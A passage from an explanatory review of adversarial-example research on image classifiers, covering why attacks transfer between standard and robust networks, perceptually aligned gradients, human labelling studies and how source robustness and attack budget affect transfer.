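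Network depth, as well as training method, influences alignment. Na and colleagues found that perturbations from separately initialised networks became less correlated as the networks got deeper. With 110 layers, a single-step-trained target kept 73.2% accuracy against attacks from another single-step-trained network and 70.5% against attacks from a standard one. Matching the target's training method therefore no longer helped the attacker, although it had helped a lot with 20 layers.

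### Why would standard models share a direction that robust models lack?

The formula takes the gradients as given. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a reason why they differ. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

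$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A feature is fragile if it is useful but not robustly useful. In the cat and truck example, an attack with a limit of 0.4 lowers the strong feature from 1 to 0.6, so it is robust, and the weak ones from 0.2 to −0.2, so they are fragile. The hypothesis is that ordinary photographs contain many fragile features that people can't see, and that standard models rely on them because they improve accuracy. Models trained on similar data would then learn similar fragile features, and an attack that reverses those features would fool many standard models. A robust model would have learned not to rely on most of them.

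Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry information about the label by training a network on mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. They gave every picture in a class the label of one other class, then added a small adversarial perturbation that made a standard network predict the new label. To a person, every picture still looked mislabelled. A new network trained on these pictures classified 43.7% of unmodified test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures was paired with the wrong labels, so the network must have learned the right classes from the perturbations.

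They also linked this to transfer by training five architectures on pictures of this kind, made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones that attacks from the ResNet-50 fooled most often after standard training. This fits the idea that attacks transfer between models that learn the same fragile features.

In another experiment, researchers altered the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used. Standard training on those images produced a fairly robust network. What a model learns therefore depends on the features in its training data as well as on the training method.

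### Can the same cosine produce unequal transfer?

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical case that shows how fragile features turn the gradient. Two classes have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary. The best standard classifier has a gradient in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it gives high weight to a feature that varies little, even if its average is also small. Adversarial training against L2 attacks learns the same mean, but for small enough training radii it replaces $\Sigma$ with

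$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the training radius grows. In effect, training adds variance to every feature, which makes the most difference to features that had little.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a second, independent feature has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Each mean is one standard deviation from zero, so the two are equally useful, but a much smaller change can reverse the second. The standard classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. With $\lambda = 1$, the robust classifier gives them weights of about 0.38 and 0.09, so it relies mainly on the larger feature. The cosine between the two classifiers' gradients is 0.33. The table shows the L2 length an attack needs to change the answer for an average picture.

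| Attack made on | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.20 | 3.05 |
| Robust model | 0.61 | 1.00 |

In both directions, a transferred attack must be about three times as long as a white-box attack. The length needed rises from 0.20 to about 0.6 for the standard model, and from 1.00 to about 3 for the robust one. An attack of length 1.2 therefore fools both models if it was made on the robust model, but only the standard model if it was made on the standard one. Equal alignment can thus produce very unequal transfer, and transfer is weaker from standard to robust, as in most of the experiments that exclude clean errors. Transfer from robust to standard is also weak in real networks, so their gradients are probably less well aligned than in this example.

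### How well does the fragile-features hypothesis hold up?

The hypothesis explains why standard models from different designers share weaknesses, which the gradient formula alone does not. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that it covers every adversarial example. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial perturbations that did not transfer and could not be used to train a new network to classify pictures. These exceptions fit the hypothesis quite well, since perturbations without useful features should neither transfer nor help a network learn to classify.

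Robust and fragile features may be less distinct than the examples suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features depend on the same patterns as more robust ones, and uses this to build targeted attacks that transfer well. If they share patterns, an attack on a standard model could disturb some of what a robust model uses, and transfer to robust models would be weak but not zero.

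Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the misalignment. They suggest that adversarial examples lie outside the normal range of photographs, so adversarial training amounts to training on different data, and that any such change in the data changes the gradient's direction. In support, they found that several common ways of altering training data without any attack also lowered the cosine similarity between a network's gradients and those of standard networks. Blending two pictures and their labels had a large effect, as did softening the labels, but blanking out parts of a picture had little effect.

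However, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on unaltered pictures with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. Their gradients aligned well with those of adversarially trained networks. Different training data can't explain that similarity, but both methods discourage reliance on features that small changes can reverse. Both explanations may be partly right, but I find the fragile-features one more convincing for the large gap between standard and robust models.

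### Where does the linear account fail?

The formula treats the gradient as constant over the perturbation, so it omits the next term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Doubling the budget doubles the linear term but quadruples this one, so the formula becomes less accurate as the budget grows. It should be more accurate on robust targets, because Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature.

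The formula implies that no transferred attack can beat a white-box attack of the same kind, but results for standard networks already contradict this at 8/255. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the wide standard network kept 32.7% accuracy under a one-step white-box attack and only 21.3% when the attack came from a separately trained copy. Evidently, the gradient at the original picture did not predict the loss 8/255 away well.

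The one-step white-box attack raised the wide single-step-trained network's accuracy by 4.8 points, to 95.1%, instead of lowering it. Na and colleagues traced a similar effect to a change in the gradient's direction. Between about 1/255 and 3/255 along the attack direction, the new gradient pointed slightly against the original one, so going further lowered the loss.

Multi-step attacks can also end up far from where the first gradient pointed. Mądry and colleagues found that some successful perturbations went against the gradient at the original image, and that the correlation with that gradient fell as the perturbation budget increased. When they attacked the same network and image from many random starting points, the final perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another but reached similar losses. Because two perturbations can look unrelated and still work equally well against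 the same model, a low correlation between perturbations is weaker evidence of poor transfer than a low cosine between gradients.

Large budgets can also let an attack activate features that had no gradient at the original picture. In the robust digit network, a dark pixel has no effect until its brightness passes the threshold, so the formula predicts no damage from any change to it. But the network's accuracy under white-box attack dropped sharply soon after the budget passed the training radius of 0.3. Gradients at the original picture are therefore least reliable for attacks well beyond the training radius, including many of the transfer experiments at 16/255.

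## Why do attacks made on strongly robust models look meaningful to people yet leave standard models unmoved?

An attack changes a picture in the ways that most affect the source model's answer, so the changes reflect what that model has learned. When the source is a standard model, they look like faint noise. When the source is strongly robust and the budget is large, the picture begins to look like another class; a horse can gain a zebra's stripes, for example. At the usual small budgets, standard models mostly keep their original answer when attacked from robust sources, though these attacks do fool them on some pictures.

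### What do the perturbations look like?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, first reported the effect in adversarially trained networks. They ran PGD on test images with budgets far above the training radius. The adversarial examples from standard networks looked like noisy copies of the originals. Those from robust networks had such obvious features of another class that people could often mistake them for it. Blending an original with its attacked version in varying proportions produced a smooth, fairly plausible change from one class to the other.

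The difference was already visible in the gradient at the unmodified picture. When plotted as an image, a standard network's gradient had no pattern that a person could make out, while a robust network's gradient followed edges and other noticeable features. Researchers call gradients like the robust network's "perceptually aligned". They use the term both for how a single gradient looks and for the fact that following the gradient step by step produces a recognisable object.

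Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this effect to make pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They ran targeted PGD on robust ResNet-50 networks to change photographs from one class to another, fill in missing patches and turn rough sketches into realistic animals. The table gives some settings from both papers. "Animal groups" are nine broad categories, such as dogs and insects, built from ImageNet classes.

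| Study | Pictures | Norm | Training radius | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 4/255 | 32/255 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Animal groups | L2 | 1 | 40 |
| Santurkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Santurkar and colleagues | Animal groups | L2 | 3.5 | 300 |
| Santurkar and colleagues | Horses and zebras | L2 | 5 | 60 |

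These budgets are 8 to 86 times the training radius. For pictures of the usual ImageNet size, the largest possible L2 distance is about 388, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*). A budget of 300 therefore lets the attacker replace the entire picture. Even a budget of 40 is enough to change every pixel value by about a tenth of the brightness range. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes as large as theirs could alter the picture's true class.

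The features that appear in these attacks are the ones the model has learned, whether or not they are sensible. Santurkar and colleagues also trained an L-infinity robust network to tell horses from zebras, and it seemed to associate horses with blue sky. Attacks meant to turn zebras into horses did not produce believable horses.

Perturbations made on standard models also have some structure. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) looked for a single perturbation that would work on every CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255. The strongest ones for a standard network had geometric shapes and checkerboard patterns, and they cut its accuracy from 95.2% to about 13% or lower. The same method lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about one point, to 86.1%. A fixed texture that means nothing to people can therefore fool a standard network, while an attack on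 a robust network has to fit the particular picture.

### Why does robust training make gradients meaningful?

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the effect to adversarial training removing a model's reliance on fragile features. The model's gradient then has to point towards larger features, which people are more likely to notice.

The effect does not require adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the picture:

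$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with added random noise, then attacked a smoothed version of it with an L2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The attacked pictures resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network. The attack tended to draw one coherent object when smoothing was strong ($\sigma = 1$), but scattered parts of the object around the picture when it was weak ($\sigma = 0.25$). Kaur and colleagues judged these pictures by eye and did not measure the size of the difference.

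Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested whether the link also holds in reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*. They trained classifiers directly to have meaningful gradients, and the classifiers became considerably more robust. Meaningful gradients are therefore unlikely to be just an accidental by-product of one training method.

*MAGIC* (2022), which uses a mildly robust classifier to edit pictures, contrasts two earlier explanations. One is that adversarial training makes a network learn higher-level features. The other is that it keeps the gradient close to the manifold of natural images. This manifold is the set of natural-looking pictures, which forms a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. From any photograph, a few directions lead along the surface to other natural pictures, but most lead off it to pictures no camera would produce.

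Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, developed the manifold explanation in most detail. They split the gradient of a network's output $f$ into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. A small random change $u$ alters the output by about $u \cdot \nabla f$. If the change is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel value, the average squared effect is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. For the part of the noise that leads off the surface, it is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$. Therefore

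$$\frac{\text{effect of the off-manifold noise}}{\text{effect of all the noise}} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

For small changes, a network that barely reacts to unnatural changes must have a gradient that points almost entirely along the surface.

This does not yet explain why robust training has that effect, since it discourages sensitivity in every direction equally. Srinivas and colleagues answer with the example of a penalty on the gradient's size. With an ordinary loss $\ell$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, training minimises

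$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2\right]$$

The network needs some gradient along the surface to tell one natural picture from another, so reducing that part raises the ordinary loss. Reducing the part that points off the surface barely raises it, because every training picture lies on the surface. Srinivas and colleagues argue this informally, without a general proof.

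Their experiments fit the argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, and estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures. As they increased the strength of robust training, the networks became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it hardly changed. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy fell sharply.

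Srinivas and colleagues measured how meaningful the gradients were by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which point towards more typical pictures. The similarity peaked at intermediate strengths of robust training. Gaziv and colleagues found a comparable peak when they tested people. Attacks on a network trained with an L2 radius of 3 changed people's answers more efficiently than attacks on networks trained with radii of 1 or 10.

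However, the manifold explanation depends on an assumption about which features natural pictures contain. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies along the part of the surface that carries information about the label. They assume that such gradients look meaningful to people. If photographs contain many fragile features that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the best possible classifier would use them, and its gradient could look like noise. Robust training would then have to remove fragile features, as Tsipras and colleagues propose, as well as unnatural directions. It is therefore best to treat the two accounts as parts of one explanation, in which the manifold account covers changes that no natural picture contains and the account of Tsipras and colleagues covers real but fragile patterns.

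Even a robust network can be confident about a great many pictures that mean nothing to people, so following its gradient does not always produce a meaningful picture. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed a network's gradient until the network gave one class a probability above 90%. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the pictures of a class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class. Across 18 networks, the pictures varied in fewer directions for the more robust ones. But even the most robust networks produced pictures that matched human perception only for the few classes with the fewest directions.

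### Do people really see another class?

Gaziv and colleagues tested this with 119 people online. In each trial, a participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories. The pictures came from attacks on four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10.

With an L2 budget of 30, attacks on the robust network with a radius of 3 changed the category people chose about 90% of the time. When the attacks targeted a specific category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Attacks on the standard network with the same budget had hardly any effect on people's answers. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, did not work either, so the changes produced by attacking the robust network were unusually efficient.

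The effect was about as strong at all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste probably does not explain it. When the attack started from random noise instead of a photograph, people still chose the target category 70% of the time. However, some of these pictures were unconvincing, and people had only nine answers to choose from.

People were still less sensitive than robust networks. Disrupting people to the same degree took a perturbation about twice as large as the one needed for a second network trained in the same way as the source.

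At the smaller budgets common in benchmarks, far fewer pictures appear to change class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the network misclassified. The people were right on about 64% of them on average, and each person did much better on the unmodified versions.

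Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The attack left 727 of the 10,000 test pictures (about 7%) invalid, with no readable original class. In about 280 of these, or 39%, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the pictures looked like a particular wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

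These percentages are rough. Only three people rated the pictures, all of them researchers on the project, and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so the 2,629 pictures must include about 630 that it misclassified without an attack. Some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise from the start.

### Why do standard models mostly keep the original answer?

Differences in budget explain much of the puzzle. The most striking pictures come from L2 budgets of 30 or more, while the weakest transfer results come from much smaller ones. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people began to choose the attacker's category more than 10% of the time at an L2 budget of about 9. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 on pictures of the same size allows an L2 length of at most 6.1. Wang and colleagues used that budget to attack a standard ResNet-50 with pictures made on a robust one,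 so probably few of their pictures would have looked like a new class to people. The results of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that most CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at 8/255 would not look like a new class either.

Large changes can affect a standard model. Santurkar and colleagues scored their generated ImageNet pictures with the Inception Score, which is high when a standard network called Inception labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. Their pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, but did worse on a different measure of realism. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the pictures scored so well because they were in effect adversarial examples that transferred to the Inception network.

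Researchers have therefore tested how the perturbation budget changes people's answers, but the evidence for standard models is less direct because the Inception Score does not show whether the network chose the intended class. The budget also can't be the whole explanation, because a small change was enough to fool the robust source model.

This difference probably arises because the perturbation leaves most of the fragile evidence for the original class in place, as in the cat and truck example. A modest change to the larger features can change the robust model's prediction, while a standard model can still use the fragile evidence to identify the original class.

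Some of the measurements by Srinivas and colleagues support this explanation. Random changes along the manifold affected the outputs of weakly and moderately robust networks about equally. A standard network therefore seems to respond to natural-looking changes, which suggests that other evidence keeps its answer from changing. Standard networks also start out more confident. Salvatore and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, standard networks often give their answer at least 95% probability, compared with 60% to 70% for robust networks on pictures they classify correctly. But confidence is a poor measure of how much evidence a network uses, since rescaling the network's outputs changes its confidence.

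None of these studies tested the explanation directly. One test would run the same attack from photographs and from random noise with equal budgets. Noise has no fragile evidence for an original class, so if the explanation is right, attacks that start from noise should affect standard models more. The pictures generated by Santurkar and colleagues can't settle this, because they combined a large budget with a blurred random starting pattern based on the target class. A second test would remove the fragile features of the original class from a picture attacked on a robust model, and check whether standard models then changed their answers. An L-infinity attack may already remove some of these features by accident, since it changes even pixels that barely matter to the source model.

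Another possible explanation, with weaker evidence, is that the perturbation changes parts of the picture, or scales of detail, to which standard models give little weight. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on a subset of the spatial frequencies that neural networks use (low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry fine detail). If that finding holds for standard networks, a change that people notice should fall within a range that these networks use too.

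An experiment by Srinivas and colleagues counts against the idea that standard models give no weight to the meaningful regions of an image. They added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits as a distraction, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. The standard network was more sensitive to noise on the digit than on the letter, although the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

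However, the experiment used simple pictures and random noise, so its results may not hold for attacks on photographs. A direct test would split a perturbation from a robust model into frequency bands and measure how each band affects standard and robust targets. For now, the small perturbation budget and the fragile evidence that survives the attack together explain the weak transfer better than a difference in frequencies or regions does.

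### Is it still an adversarial example if people relabel it too?

The usual definition assumes that the original label stays correct. Croce and colleagues state this openly, saying that benchmarks use perturbation sizes that should not change any picture's true label. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the assumption fails for some CIFAR-10 pictures even at the standard perturbation size of 8/255.

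How to describe these failures depends on what makes a label correct. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the label as a description of what the picture shows, so a picture that no longer shows a horse is invalid test data. Gaziv and colleagues treat the change in people's answers as a disruption of human perception, which implies that the original category is still correct and that the image fooled both people and the network. The first view seems more useful for testing a classifier. If a careful viewer sees a dog in an altered photograph of a horse, a model that outputs "dog" has done what its users want.

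The second view makes more sense for security, where the origin of the picture may matter. An attacker who alters a photograph submitted as evidence has misled its viewers whatever the classifier outputs. But we can't expect a better classifier to solve that problem if people make the same mistake even with plenty of time.

An attack distorts transfer scores when it changes a picture enough that people would label it differently. Scoring still uses the original label, so a target model that switches to the new label counts as fooled even though its answer matches what people see. A standard model that keeps the original label can count as resistant even though people would call its answer wrong, because it has merely failed to respond to a real change in the picture.

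Excluding pictures in which people no longer see the original class can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose an attack on a robust source model produces 1,000 pictures, and people no longer see the original class in 70 of them. A second robust model misclassifies 120 of the 1,000, including 50 of those 70. A standard model misclassifies 100, including 10 of those 70. Among the other 930 pictures, the robust model makes 70 errors and the standard model makes 90.

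| Target | All 1,000 pictures | Without the 70 relabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Standard | 10.0% | 9.7% |

Including the relabelled pictures makes the attack seem to transfer better to the robust model. Removing them also changes the white-box success rate used in normalised transfer. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed their 727 invalid pictures, their network's error under attack fell from 26.3% to 20.5%.

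The correction should matter little for attacks made on standard models, because these attacks rarely change what people see. It should also be small at 4/255 on ImageNet, if the estimate from Gaziv and colleagues carries over to L-infinity attacks. It could be very large at an L2 budget of 30, where most people's answers change, so a high transfer rate at that size may partly reflect standard models responding correctly to new content. The correction takes a lot of labeling, because each source model changes the pictures in its own way and people would have to identify the invalid ones again for every source, attack and budget.

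## Why do some studies find that robust models make the best sources?

In most comparisons so far, attacks crafted on standard models did far more damage to other standard models than attacks crafted on robust models. *Defense That Attacks* reports the opposite for ImageNet. The table shows the targets' average accuracy under attack, with the drop from their clean accuracy in brackets, in percentage points.

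| Source | Standard targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 32.9% (45.4) | 48.1% (16.2) |
| Robust | 26.6% (51.7) | 13.2% (51.2) |

Robust sources did more damage to both kinds of target, lowering the accuracy of each by about 51 points. The 13.2% stands out partly because the robust targets were already making many more mistakes before the attack.

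The conflict with other studies is therefore about standard targets. In the ImageNet tests by Fenaux and colleagues, standard sources did about four times as much damage to these targets as the median robust source did.

In *Defense That Attacks*, robust sources led by only 6.3 points on standard targets, and nearly half of that lead came from one of the four sources, MobileNetV2. In 5 of the 32 pairs of models, the standard source did more damage than its robust version. Three of those pairs consisted of a small and a large model from the same family, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. The robust sources' lead was largest when a convolutional network attacked a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer's accuracy averaged 52.4% against the standard convolutional sources and 34.7% against the robust ones.

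A robust source may therefore help most when the target has a very different design. This could partly explain why Mądry and colleagues found such a large advantage for standard sources, since their source and target had the same architecture. But it can't explain the ImageNet result of Fenaux and colleagues, who averaged over 68 standard targets.

### How robust were these robust models?

*Defense That Attacks* collected 36 architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Its transfer test used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets. Each average in the table covers 32 pairs of models and 2,000 pictures, two from each ImageNet class.

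The researchers used free adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation than the usual method. It trains on each batch of pictures four times in a row, and each time a single gradient calculation updates both the perturbation and the network's weights. The perturbation builds up over several steps, as in PGD, but the network changes between steps. The training radius was 2/255. For the convolutional networks, the researchers used the loss on unmodified pictures to decide when to stop training, a criterion that does not select for robustness.

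The resulting models resisted only small perturbations. A 20-step white-box PGD attack left the robust DenseNet121 with 33.3% accuracy at 2/255, 13.3% at 4/255 and 8.1% at 5/255. The other three robust sources kept between 3.8% and 7.9% at 5/255.

The transferred attacks had a budget of 16/255, eight times the training radius, and at that size even an inefficient attack can defeat these models. They left the eight robust targets with an average accuracy of 13.2%. White-box PGD left the same targets with 16.0% at 4/255 and 10.1% at 5/255, so the transferred attacks needed three to four times the budget to reduce accuracy as much.

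The attack also differed from plain PGD. Momentum integrated gradients computes the gradient at 20 versions of the picture, from nearly black to full brightness. It averages these gradients, multiplies the result by the pixel values and combines it with the directions from earlier steps. In the paper's own comparison, this attack transferred between convolutional networks and transformers, while PGD did not.

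### Does a larger attack budget favour robust sources?

Wang and colleagues found weak transfer from a robust ResNet-50 to a standard one at a perturbation budget of 4/255, with PGD examples succeeding on 5.6% of pictures. At 16/255, PGD examples made on a robust Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled standard models on 78.5% of pictures. Examples made on a standard ResNet-50 with the same attack and budget had an average success rate of only 6.2%.

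The first two figures differ in source model as well as budget, so they don't show the effect of the budget alone. The 78.5% is also an average that includes a standard Swin-B target, which the attack fooled on 95.6% of pictures. The average for the other three architectures was 72.8%.

Some other tests by Wang and colleagues kept the source the same. When they raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255, PGD's success rate on the robust Swin-B rose from 32.4% to 92.4%. The examples made on Swin-B fooled three other robust models on an average of 7.6% of pictures at the smaller budget and 36.4% at the larger one.

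Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on standard targets because they ran PGD on the same kinds of source at three perturbation budgets. The table gives average success rates against four standard networks of other designs. The robust sources were adversarially trained with L2 perturbations.

| Attack budget | CIFAR-10, standard source | CIFAR-10, robust source | ImageNette, standard source | ImageNette, robust source |
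|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 11.3% | 16.6% |
| 8/255 | 81.1% | 86.9% | 27.1% | 58.1% |
| 16/255 | 93.8% | 96.8% | 59.1% | 97.1% |

On ImageNette, the robust source's lead grew from 5 points at 4/255 to 38 at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 the lead stayed small, partly because both sources had success rates close to 100% at the largest budget. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard source was clearly better against one of the four targets, DenseNet121 (70.7% success versus 65.3%).

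The budget matters partly because a robust source resists small perturbations. An attack with a small budget often fails on the source itself, so it has little chance of fooling another model. A larger budget makes the attack more likely to succeed on the source. In L-infinity attacks, it also makes bigger changes to the many pixels that barely matter to the robust source but may matter to a standard target.

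Image degradation, which Wang and colleagues warn of at a perturbation budget of 16/255, can't fully explain why examples from the robust Swin-B fooled standard models. Examples from the standard ResNet-50 had the same budget but rarely fooled other standard models, so the Swin-B perturbations must have contained patterns that were more effective at fooling them.

People may have been able to see some of that content. On an ordinary ImageNet picture, a perturbation within a budget of 16/255 can have an L2 length of up to about 24. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, people began to choose the attacker's category at a length of about 9, though those were L2 attacks on a different robust network. Some of the 78.5% may therefore be pictures whose original label no longer fits, and finding out how many would require human labels.

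### What happens as the source becomes more robust?

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) varied the source's training radius but kept its architecture the same. The sources were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 radii of 0 (a standard model), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. They made targeted examples from 1,000 pictures with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The attack took 300 steps and used momentum, random changes to the picture's size and position, and gradient blurring, all of which tend to improve transfer.

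The table shows how often standard target models gave the label the attacker chose. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

| Target | Source radius 0 | Source radius 0.1 | Source radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks (average) | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet121 (one of the eight) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
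| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For convolutional targets, success peaked at an L2 radius of about 0.1, which is a tiny amount of robustness. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness step out of 255. At a radius of 1, the robust source was still better than the standard one on average, but worse against DenseNet121 and NASNetLarge. For transformer targets, more robust sources worked better.

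Success against standard targets kept falling beyond a radius of 1. Springer and colleagues also measured how well the networks' internal features transferred, which puts numbers on the decline. They altered one picture until the source's second-to-last layer responded to it much as it did to a second picture. They then showed both pictures to a target and calculated the cosine similarity between its responses. Averaged over the eight convolutional targets, the similarity was:

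| Source's L2 training radius | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in the target | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

By a radius of 3, the robust source had almost no advantage over a standard one, and by 5 it was slightly worse. Transformers still responded a little more similarly at radius 5 than at radius 0.

Against robust networks trained with an L2 radius of 3, by contrast, attacks made on a standard source almost never produced the chosen label, and success rose substantially as the source became more robust. An attacker should therefore use a mildly robust source if they expect a standard convolutional target, and a more robust source if they expect a robust target.

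The position of the peak depends on the attack as well as the source. The results in the first table come from the logit loss, which directly raises the network's score for the chosen class. With the more common cross-entropy loss, average success against the eight convolutional networks was 12.8% from the standard source, 53.5% from the source trained at a radius of 0.1 and 61.2% from the one trained at a radius of 1, so the more robust of the two adversarially trained sources was now better. This weaker loss also made robust sources look more useful, because it worked so poorly on the standard source. The source trained at a radius of 1 was nearly five times as successful as the standard one with cross-entropy, but only 1.3 times as successful with the logit loss.

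A robust source may partly make up for a weak attack such as plain PGD, which normally uses cross-entropy. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues raised the average success rate of a standard ResNet-50 source from 6.2% to 71.9% by switching from PGD to OPS. With OPS and a standard ConvNeXt-B source, they reached 95.5%, compared with 78.5% for PGD with a robust Swin-B source.

### Why does transfer rise and then fall?

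Zhang and colleagues attribute the curve to two opposing effects of adversarial training. It makes the source model smoother, which helps transfer, but it also makes the model's gradients less aligned with those of standard models, which hurts transfer.

A model is smooth if its loss has little curvature, so that the gradient stays nearly the same as the picture changes. The direction an attack finds at the original picture then remains useful as the attack changes the picture further. If the source model's loss has high curvature, each step of the attack can respond to small irregularities in the loss that no other model shares.

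Adversarial training encourages smoothness because it penalises the highest loss near each picture. Suppose the loss is at a local minimum at the original picture, so that its gradient there is zero. For an L2 training radius $r$, the highest nearby loss is then approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} r^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The penalty on curvature grows with the square of the radius. Real pictures only come close to the assumed minimum, but measurements by Zhang and colleagues showed the predicted fall in curvature.

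Most of that fall came at small radii. Larger radii made the already smooth networks only slightly smoother, while the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of standard models kept falling. Transfer therefore improves at first, then gets worse once the loss of alignment outweighs the remaining gain in smoothness.

Springer and colleagues had suggested something similar, that a network ignores more of the fragile features as it becomes more robust. This fits well with the falling gradient similarity and the rise for robust targets, which would ignore many of the same features.

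The trade-off can also help explain the effect of budget. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely smoothness and gradient similarity tracked transfer success across many sources trained in different ways. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.54 at 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation with gradient similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76. The other three CIFAR-10 targets showed the same pattern, but the changes on ImageNette were smaller and less consistent. The success of a short perturbation depends mostly on its starting direction, while that of a longer one also depends on whether that direction stays useful.

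Together, smoothness and gradient similarity accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer success, depending on the target and budget. This is strong evidence for a correlation, though other differences between the training methods could have contributed.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence by making sources smoother without adversarial training. They combined two methods. One penalised the sensitivity of the network's outputs to changes in pixel values. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation, looked for weights that could be changed slightly without raising the loss much. Adversarial examples made on the resulting sources fooled CIFAR-10 targets on an average of 81.0% of pictures at 4/255, compared with 57.0% for adversarially trained sources. On ImageNette at 8/255, the figures were 77.3% and 58.1%. Adversarial training is therefore one way to make a source smooth, but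 not the best one for attacking standard models.

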